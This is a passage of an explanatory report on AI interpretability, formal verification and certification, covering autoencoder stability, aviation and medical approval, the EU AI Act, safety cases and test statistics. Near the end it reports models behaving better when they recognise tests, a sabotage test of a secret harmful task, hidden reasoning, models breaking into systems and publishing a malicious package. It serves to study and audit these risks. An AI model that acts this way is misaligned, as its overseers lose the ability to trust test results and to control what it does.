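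| Model and stand-in | One synonym: average, worst layer | Full rephrasing: average, worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67, 0.47 | 0.38, 0.20 |
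| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66, 0.54 | 0.42, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64, 0.56 | 0.35, 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49, 0.37 | 0.20, 0.12 |

An index of 0.05 means that about two of the 20 features remained. The paper's headline drops of 73% and 95% come from the GPT-2 autoencoder's worst layer, which did much worse than most of the others. Still, full rephrasing changed a large share of the features in all five model families.

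The most worrying example is a request for help to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Ladner and Althoff searched the range of activations spanned by one small change of wording, such as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point where all four biology features were missing from the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features would have missed the danger. However, the search covered everything between the activations of the reworded sentences, so the point may not correspond to any sentence that a user could type.

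Stable features aren't enough by themselves. An autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would get a perfect score. Ladner and Althoff therefore define when a stand-in is close enough to its model. Let $\mathcal{H}_k$ be a set of possible activations at layer $k$. The stand-in is $\delta$-equivalent to the model on that set if, for every $h$ in it,

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}_k(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert \mathrm{MLP}_k(h) - \mathrm{TC}_k(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta$$

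The first condition applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the second to a transcoder (TC). Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in any single entry. A smaller $\delta$ means a more faithful stand-in.

To find $\delta$, they treated the difference between the model's component and its stand-in as its own network and bounded its output with zonotopes. They searched for the smallest $\delta$ the verifier could prove, and used an attack to search for the largest error that actually occurs. The true value of $\delta$ lies between the two. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

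For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the typical proven $\delta$ was below 1. That isn't very reassuring, because rewording a sentence can shift the model's activations by about as much. Results were worse at later layers, where the errors found by attacks also grew, so a loose verifier can't fully explain the decline.

### Training a stand-in to be easier to verify

A developer can train the stand-in to lower the provable bound on its error. Ladner and Althoff further trained an existing autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, instead of only the errors on ordinary text. The provable bound on $\delta$ fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14 on average. They consider the drop in active features a gain in interpretability, but having fewer features only helps if the remaining ones still mean something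 to people.

The features themselves remained unstable, with only 2 or 3 of the original 20 certain to stay in the top 20. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others could outrank it across the whole set of activations. The proof gives only a minimum, so more may stay in practice.

Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 rather than the autoencoder. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the cases where one word was replaced with a synonym, and a faithful stand-in should reflect those changes. Ladner and Althoff conclude that GPT-2 is fragile, which is plausible, but a different word can also justify predicting a different continuation.

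The biggest limitation is that the sets $\mathcal{H}_k$ may not contain the activations of every allowed rewording. Ideally, a verifier would follow every allowed rewording through the model, but verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model. The researchers instead built a separate set at each layer from the activations of sampled rewordings, and proved that the autoencoder is accurate inside each set.

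Connecting the layers would require proving that everything leaving one layer's set lands inside the next layer's set. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the set is about five times too small for that. Enlarging it would loosen the bound there and could cause the same problem in later layers. Even connecting every layer wouldn't show that the autoencoder has a feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

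### Repairs that come with a proof

For small networks, developers can make the proof part of the repair. In 2021 Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur showed how to find the smallest change to one layer that makes a network meet a specification. Suppose the two-unit network must satisfy $y \le 0.05$ for every $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and the developer may change only the weights on its two units:

$$y = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

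Both weights start at 1. On either side of $x = 1$ only one unit is active, so $y$ follows a straight line and is highest at that end of the range. Two conditions, $0.1a \le 0.05$ and $0.1b \le 0.05$, therefore cover infinitely many inputs. The smallest change that satisfies them sets $a = b = 0.5$. Larger networks need many more conditions, but if each is linear in the weights, standard software can find the smallest change or show that none exists.

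The proof covers only the properties in the specification. At $x = 3$, the repair lowers the network's output from 2 to 1, although the specification didn't require that. The developer could add the condition that $y$ stays at 2 when $x = 3$, but this requires $a = 1$, which contradicts $a \le 0.5$. No change to these two weights can satisfy both conditions. The developer would at least find this out before using the repair, whereas someone who relied on tests would have to think of trying $x = 3$.

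*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent example of a repair method that guarantees fairness. When a developer has no specification, the tool NNrepair can use *Prophecy* to infer one from the network's activations and then solve for a repair that satisfies it. But an inferred specification describes how the network tends to behave when it is right, which may differ from what the developer wants. These methods are also hard to scale because the number of straight-line pieces in a network can grow enormously with its size.

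### What AI-written proofs could change

AI systems have become very good at writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and in 2026 they used it to settle major open problems in mathematics. Researchers have begun to use this ability in verification. For example, Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to formalise steps of their method in Lean.

AI agents could remove the bottleneck of writing compact proofs by hand. People designed the 102 proof strategies for the task of finding the largest of four numbers. Agents could try thousands of strategies on every component of a larger model, and nobody would have to trust them because the proof checker would reject any invalid argument. They might also find structure in what now looks like noise. But they can't find a short reason why a model's errors cancel out if none exists.

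AI-written proofs also don't supply the specification. The theorem used by Gross and colleagues can cover any aspect of a model's performance, provided that someone can state it as a formula and say which inputs count. That was easy for the largest of four numbers. For the medical chatbot, a developer could write down a narrow requirement for multiple-choice questions:

$$\ell_{\text{correct}}(c) > \ell_{\text{patient}}(c) \quad \text{for every conversation } c \text{ in } S$$

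Here $\ell$ is the logit of each answer, and $S$ might contain every conversation that differs from a known one only by synonyms. A verifier could in principle handle this specification. But in a real consultation the chatbot writes paragraphs, and there is no formula for whether a paragraph endorses a wrong diagnosis. The developer could use a second model to classify the paragraphs, but the proof would then show only that the second model classifies them as acceptable.

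The set $S$ is just as difficult to define, because it should contain whatever patients might say, including things nobody has said yet. Even "means the same thing" is hard to define. Ladner and Althoff took their synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists eight senses of the word "culture", so replacing a word with one of its synonyms could change what a sentence means. An AI system could suggest better definitions, but someone who knows the clinic would still have to decide whether they are right, because Lean can check only that the proof follows from them.

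## What certifiers and regulators require

A developer applies for a certificate and supplies most of the evidence. A public authority or an accredited private body then judges that evidence against published requirements. The certificate covers only the use named in the application. A significant change to the product or its use, or a serious accident, can trigger a new examination.

People use the word "certified" for quite different findings:

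| Object of the certificate | What the body examines | Example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Whether a particular design meets the requirements | An aircraft's type certificate | Safety in uses outside the approved ones |
| Development process | Whether engineers took the required steps and kept records | Compliance with DO-178C, the aviation software standard | Whether the requirements were the right ones |
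| Organisation | Whether a company has suitable staff, procedures and lines of responsibility | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Whether any particular model is safe |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how a given model behaves, so a certified company's models can still behave badly. For example, Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and its models broke into real companies' systems the following year.

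The stated use matters just as much. A chatbot sold for diagnosing patients is a medical device and needs the relevant approvals, but a general assistant usually isn't a medical device, even if patients describe their symptoms to it every day.

### How an aircraft system gets approved

Suppose a company wants to install a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image and helps the pilot line up with it. In simplified form, approval goes like this:

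1. The company describes the function, the conditions in which it will operate and what the crew will do.
2. It works out what could happen if the function failed. The severity determines an assurance level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety).
3. The company and the aviation authority agree which requirements apply and what would count as meeting them.
4. The company produces the evidence. The authority reviews documents, audits the work and witnesses some of the tests.
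5. The authority approves the design, usually with limits on its use.
6. The company reports problems in service and seeks approval for significant changes. The authority can order corrections or ground the aircraft.

Authorities examine the development process as well as the product because testing can't show that a product meets the strictest safety targets. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without a failure (by the $3/n$ rule), or about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

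### Why traceability breaks down for learned networks

In conventional aviation software, engineers divide each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for them. Reviewers then check that each requirement has code that implements it, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement to make sure the software contains no unrequested functions. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run.

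A neural network can pass these checks without anyone learning much about it. Its code consists mostly of matrix multiplication routines, which engineers can trace to a requirement to multiply matrices, and processing a single runway image may execute nearly every line. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies to US regulators, says the gap in current certification is that people can't directly understand the model's design and that its low-level details don't trace to functional needs. The problem starts before training, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels make a runway. That is also why the company wanted a learned network.

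Circuit analysis assigns functions to parts of a network, so it could help restore the missing links. It would help with the downward trace, but the upward trace is much harder, because a circuit that accounts for 90% of a behaviour leaves most of the network without a stated purpose, and an unwanted function could be there.

### What aviation guidance asks for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes "learning assurance", which its 2024 guidance defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model performs well enough on new data and under disturbance. Much of the scrutiny therefore moves from the code to the data.

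For the runway network, the company would first define an operational design domain, the exact conditions the network has to handle, which might include certain runway widths, approach angles, light levels and kinds of weather. The company would then show that its data represents those conditions, test the network on data it hasn't seen, and monitor for conditions outside the domain once the system is in service. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's newer draft, the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. The domain is a weaker substitute because it only establishes where the test results should apply, while tracing gives a reason for each part of the software.

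EASA also requires explainability for two audiences. Pilots need information they can use while flying, such as a warning that the network's output is uncertain. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need much more detail about the model's inner workings to find its limits, biases and errors. Both kinds of information must be "understandable, reliable, and relevant". Reliability is difficult to achieve with many interpretability tools. For example, an autoencoder feature is hard to present as reliable information about the aircraft if it disappears when the autoencoder is retrained.

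However, EASA's guidance doesn't make approval depend on a full explanation. If developers can't explain a network well enough, EASA asks them to deal with the remaining risk in other ways. For example, a conventional program could compare the runway network's estimate with satellite navigation and disconnect the network when the two disagree. EASA will also initially limit networks trained on labelled examples to levels below A and B, the levels at which a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

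In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A natural language autoencoder, which is an interpretability tool, would probably fail qualification, but auditors could still use it to find leads, as Anthropic did when it traced Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers to the training data.

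Most of these requirements are still in draft. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds coverage of reinforcement learning and of systems that act with little or no human involvement, and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

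The industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, is also late. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning would be outside its scope. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but gives no regulatory guidance on which tools and methods would meet them. An applicant offering a circuit or a probe as evidence would therefore have to persuade the authority case by case.

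### How medical regulators handle updates

Aviation's draft standard keeps a model fixed once it is in service. Medical regulators have planned more for change, since a model that reads X-rays may need retraining when hospitals buy new scanners. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests for each, and the likely effects on safety. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if each update passes the agreed tests.

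For a medical chatbot, such a plan might allow retraining against sycophancy if the new version passes tests with insistent patients, doubtful patients and patients who are right. It could not reasonably allow "any update that improves the model", because the regulator has to know in advance what will change and how to detect harm. This is difficult for a company that builds its chatbot on another developer's model, because the company may have a new device to assess if the developer replaces that model.

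### What certifiers think of explanation methods

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in AI certification and explainable AI (XAI) between January and March 2024 for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). All the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

The experts had found explanation methods useful in development for finding errors, checking whether a model's decisions were plausible and understanding their data better. Some therefore wanted the methods used in certification too, as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal proof. Others expected them to have little influence on certification, either because it already relies heavily on performance thresholds or because explanations of complex systems can't be complete and robust enough.

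The experts had doubts because different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, with no way to tell which is right, and because some methods give results that other people can't reproduce. They agreed almost unanimously that explainability can't really be measured, or at least not without user studies, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. Many used SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a decision, because it was free and easy to run, although they knew of the criticisms and doubted its reliability.

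Two experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. A manufacturer who submits a heat map might be honestly mistaken about the model. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which current methods can hardly support, or the certifier has to examine how it was produced, which takes expertise that many certifiers lack. Aviation's rules for qualifying tools partly address this problem, but someone still has to devise a qualification test for explanations.

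Another expert pointed to assumptions that testers of ordinary software rarely write down, such as that a single test can stand for a whole class of similar inputs, and that a competent programmer doesn't produce completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption is safe for a neural network, which may find a runway in one image and miss it in another that looks the same to a person.

Fresz and colleagues conducted 15 interviews with experts recruited through their own contacts, which is too limited a sample to show how common a view is among certifiers. The experts were mainly judging older methods such as SHAP, and some were hopeful about mechanistic ones. But their main objections also apply to sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which can give unstable or false results even when everyone involved is honest.

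Some standards already mention interpretability. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than accidental patterns, and that developers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail test. This requires much less than explaining the model. Developers could largely satisfy the recommendation by ablating a suspected shortcut and measuring what changes.

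### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates some AI systems according to their use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in many regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves. For a product such as a medical device, a notified body, which is an accredited outside organisation, takes part if the product's own rules already require one. Aviation is covered separately, through rules that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is developing from the Act's high-risk requirements.

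The Act also covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers must document how they trained and tested these models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

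| Duties | Original start | Start as amended |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged; the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Further rules took effect on 2 December 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026), but the main duties for high-risk systems are still at least a year away.

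None of these provisions requires a developer to submit evidence from a model's activations. The transparency rule for high-risk systems requires that the organisation deploying the system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A developer could meet that requirement with clear instructions, accuracy figures and a list of known weaknesses, without knowing how the model works internally. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation, but it only has to cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

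The Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk to use methods "reflecting the state of the art", so regulators could come to expect white-box tests if those tests prove useful. A notified body can demand access to a trained model and its parameters, but only when all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. The Commission can itself evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. These powers let assessors examine a model's internals, but the Act sets no standard for what they should find.

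### Arrangements in the US, the UK and beyond

In the US, regulators such as the FDA approve AI products in their own fields. Outside testing of the most capable general models has depended largely on developers' cooperation. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, has tested models under voluntary agreements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far third parties took part. A developer can comply by reporting that third parties played a limited role.

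The UK AI Security Institute has more technical experience with frontier models than most regulators, as its investigation of Mythos 5 showed. But it works through agreements with developers and, unlike an aviation authority, cannot withhold a certificate.

Two international statements in late 2026 asked for more. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a September appeal by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The appeal called for mandatory testing before release and for assessment by qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

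Several developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The lists of signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments, including the UK and Japan. The US, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

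The Paris text refers in general terms to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but it commits developers only to supporting independent evaluation where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives evaluators only a chat interface could reasonably claim to comply. The signatories also agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, which might help future certifiers more than the promise to support evaluation. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

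| Arrangement | Outside assessment | Access to model internals |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Notified body in some cases | Parameters, as a last resort |
| EU, general-purpose models | Commission may evaluate | Possible through the Commission's powers |
| California's SB 53 | Developer discloses third parties' role | Not required |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement |
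| September appeal (not binding) | Mandatory, before release | "Sufficient" for judging the risks |
| Paris Call (not binding) | Where appropriate | Not specified |

### What outside assessors can inspect

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits require more than access to a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and test explanations by intervening on activations. They also wanted auditors to see documents, code and data from the model's development.

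Experience since then supports the case for wider access, mainly because reading activations hasn't been enough. Investigators have also needed to retrain models, steer them and search their training records. An assessor who gets the weights but no training data, computing power or staff to interview couldn't do much of this.

Developers' most serious objection to letting outsiders hold copies of a model is that each copy is another target for theft. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever stole it could train away its safeguards.

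Giving assessors the activations but not the weights reduces that risk without removing it. Suppose a layer multiplies each incoming vector $x$ by a secret matrix $W$, and an assessor can record both $x$ and the result $y = Wx$. After collecting $d$ independent vectors of length $d$ as the columns of a matrix $X$, with the results in $Y$, the assessor can compute

$$W = YX^{-1}$$

With vectors of 4,096 entries, 4,096 suitable recordings would be enough to recover the matrix. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a related attack to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models through the public interface, for under $20.

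The usual reply is that assessors can work on the developer's premises, or send their code to run on its servers and take away only the results, such as a probe's detection rate. The developer can limit and log what leaves. The arrangement is practical, since METR's staff worked at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation and Goodfire has agreed to work there too. But the developer controls the equipment, and an assessor who depends on the developer's software has to trust that it reports the activations accurately.

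Trade secrets are the other main objection. Details of a model's design and training data can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and assessors may later work for one. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have long handled such information under confidentiality rules, so developers can keep it from the public and still share it with an assessor. However, outsiders then can't check the assessor's reasoning. Confidentiality is easier to accept when the assessor answers to a public authority than when the developer chose the assessor and can restrict what it publishes.

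The model an assessor examines must also be the one that users get. The assessor can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and an inspector can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service. The fingerprint should also cover the system prompt, filters and monitors, since changing any of them can change what users get. Even a trivial change alters the fingerprint, so the certifier still has to decide which changes require a new examination.

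## Building and judging the case for certifying a model

An assessor who has examined the right model still has to decide whether the evidence justifies a certificate. Safety engineers organise that decision using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry.

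*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of checkable facts, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually break a large claim into sub-claims and argue for each. A defeater is a doubt that would make one of these steps fail.

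People often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that puts evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. A safety case for the medical chatbot could have the same gap. To get from the evidence that the chatbot passed 6,000 tests to the claim that it won't give in to patients at these clinics, someone has to argue that the simulated patients behave like real ones.

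### A small safety case for the medical chatbot

Suppose a group of clinics wants a certificate stating that a specific version of a chatbot abandons correct advice to please patients in fewer than one in 1,000 English consultations with the clinics' patients. The claim is deliberately narrow. A chatbot that gives bad advice from the start could satisfy it, so the clinics would need a separate case for medical accuracy.

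The case might have seven sub-claims, all of which have to hold:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Type | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders notice when the chatbot gives in | Doctors mark a sample again without seeing the first marks | Behavioural | Half-hearted agreement slips past everyone |
| The chatbot never gave in during 6,000 test consultations | Test results | Behavioural | Many of the tests reuse a few medical cases |
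| **The tests resemble real consultations (weakest link)** | A probe on the chatbot's activations can barely tell the two apart | Probing | Patients raise something no tester thought of |
| The chatbot behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test | Repeated tests with steering against recognition | Mechanistic | Steering leaves some recognition in place |
| A patient's insistence no longer drives the answer | Researchers patch the old opinion signal into the repaired model, and its answers don't change | Mechanistic | A backup component carries the opinion instead |
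| The monitor scores every reply before a patient sees it | A proof about the clinics' own software | Formal | Staff can switch the monitor off |
| The clinics use the version that passed | Matching fingerprints of the weights, prompt and filters | Cryptographic | The fingerprint omits something that affects replies |

Formal evidence plays a small part because nobody can yet prove much about a whole language model. The clinics' own software is ordinary code, so a proof about it is practical. If the chatbot passed its tests with the monitor switched on, the claim depends on that proof.

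To check whether the tests resemble real consultations, the clinics could run a pilot in which a doctor approves every reply. They would then train a probe to tell from the chatbot's activations whether a consultation came from the tests or the pilot. If the probe succeeds, the tests differ from real use in a way the chatbot could also detect. If it fails, the clinics gain only limited reassurance, because a different probe might have succeeded and a small pilot will contain few unusual patients. The sub-claim that the tests resemble real consultations is the weakest part of the case, partly because other sub-claims depend on it, since clean test results and patching experiments show only what happens on the prompts that researchers tried.

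### What a run of clean tests supports

If a model completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. If each trial were a medical consultation that took a doctor ten minutes to mark, marking three million would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 280 working years.

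The failure rate in a claim is separate from the confidence in that claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, so the claim is sunshine and the confidence is 95%. A developer can claim a lower failure rate by accepting less confidence, or the reverse, because the 3 in the rule is $-\ln 0.05$ and changes with the confidence required. The same 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 0.15% with 99% confidence, or below 0.023% with 50% confidence.

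A single failure in $n$ trials raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, so a developer who sees one would need roughly 4,700 trials to support a claimed rate of at most 0.1%. The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance. Testing until the results look good will pass bad models more often than the 5% of the time that a 95% bound allows.

Imperfect grading weakens the bound too. If graders notice only a share $g$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(gn)$. With 6,000 trials and graders who catch 90% of failures, it rises from 0.05% to 0.056%, which is tolerable. Reusing medical cases does more damage. If each case appears in $m$ trials and the results within a case have a correlation of $\rho$, the trials are worth roughly

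$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 6,000 consultations consist of 300 cases used 20 times each, with a correlation of 0.3. They are then worth about 900 independent trials, and the bound is 0.33%, which is too high for the claim.

### What internal evidence could add

Some real consultations will be unlike any test. Let $q$ be their share, $r$ the failure rate among them, and $u$ the upper bound from the tests. The overall failure rate is then at most

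$$(1-q)\,u + q\,r$$

With 6,000 clean, independent trials, $u$ is 0.05%. If 1% of consultations are unlike the tests, the claim of 0.1% holds as long as the chatbot gives in to no more than about 5% of those patients. More tests of the same kind would lower $u$ but wouldn't help the clinics estimate $q$ or $r$.

For the unfamiliar consultations, internal evidence therefore only has to support a failure rate below one in 20, rather than one in 1,000. Patching could help if it showed that the same few attention heads carry a patient's opinion whatever the wording, and that the repair addressed all of them. However, most of the opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B carried over to new question formats but fewer than half carried over to "Are you sure?", so researchers who had tested only the new formats would have overestimated how well a repair would work.

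Evaluation awareness is an extreme case. If the chatbot recognises every test and behaves better because of it, every real consultation is unlike the tests. Then $q$ is 1 and the overall failure rate is $r$, regardless of the number of clean trials.

Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others, recounts the case. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but it rose to roughly 8% when researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. If Anthropic had relied on 3,000 trials without steering and seen no misaligned behaviour, the $3/n$ rule would have given an upper bound of 0.1%, about 80 times lower than the rate with steering. The 8% is not exact, since the steering only partly suppressed recognition and may have changed other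 things. But it showed that the 0% result could not support a claim about real use.

### How doubts add up

Because all seven sub-claims about the chatbot have to hold, small doubts accumulate. Suppose a reviewer is 98% sure of six of them and 80% sure that the tests resemble real consultations. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer's overall confidence is

$$0.98^6 \times 0.8 \approx 0.71$$

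Removing every doubt about the other six would raise this only to 80%, so the developer should work on the weakest link first.

Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for a small fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which also had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They used two methods, which gave the same answer:

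$$c^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; c \approx 0.993 \qquad\qquad 7(1-c) = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; c \approx 0.993$$

The first calculation multiplies the confidences, which assumes that the doubts are independent. The second adds up the doubts, which is safe even if they aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to justify, particularly for judgements about the future. A complete safety case would also have many more components.

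Independent arguments can strengthen the case for certifying a model. If two independent arguments would each be enough alone, and each has an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. This is a good reason to want internal evidence, because a tool that reads activations may fail for different reasons than a test of the model's answers. But the two arguments are not independent if researchers checked the tool only on the consultations used in that test.

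It is also hard to know how to arrive at a figure like 98%. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong, especially if the models share a blind spot. The recommendation that outsiders explicitly look for flaws in the case seems more useful, because finding that the monitor can be switched off, for example, improves the case regardless of the figure assigned to it.

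Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that many safety cases for frontier models treat a model as safe to release because tests just before release found nothing wrong. In aviation, a safety case covers decisions made throughout a system's life, including its design, so it gives engineers' reasons for expecting the aircraft to be safe as well as the results of test flights. For the chatbot, a developer might show that it removed from the training data consultations in which doctors agreed too quickly with their patients. Without that kind of work, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

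### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument for a real model. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for a future requirement of the company's safety policy, and they knew of no similar document from another leading developer. The report covers sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible.

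Anthropic (2025) rested this conclusion on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The report then goes through nine routes to catastrophe, such as inserting hidden flaws into code or sabotaging safety research, and considers how much protection each claim offers. Anthropic also asked whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence for each of the three claims. In one test of the second claim, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without being caught. When it wrote out extended reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic acknowledged that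 better prompting might have revealed greater ability.

Anthropic gave little weight to evidence from inside the model when it argued that Opus 4 wasn't hiding its abilities. It relied on its experience with similar earlier models, and wrote that with a less familiar design it would have hoped to rely "somewhat more on model-internals-based evidence".

METR, the outside reviewer, saw an unredacted version of the report, interviewed staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It fully agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. The review process changed the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version raised 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

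METR's main objection was that a model might be able to reason in simple ways about a bad goal, or about whether it was being tested, without writing anything down. Anthropic had also acknowledged that its training probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. METR still considered this kind of hidden reasoning unlikely in Opus 4. More tests of written reasoning can't remove METR's objection, and a probe or a natural language autoencoder would have been most useful for addressing it.

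The first two claims were about what Opus 4 couldn't do. Inability is relatively easy to test, but claims about it go out of date. A year later, Claude Mythos 5 worked through more than a thousand actions to publish a malicious package. As models improve, a case like this has to depend more on the third claim, about goals, which is the hardest to support with behavioural evidence alone.

The report also doesn't argue that the risk meets a limit set in advance, which a certifier would need. Bowman and colleagues chose the name "risk report" because they were only describing the level of risk.

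### Later reports and the role of interpretability

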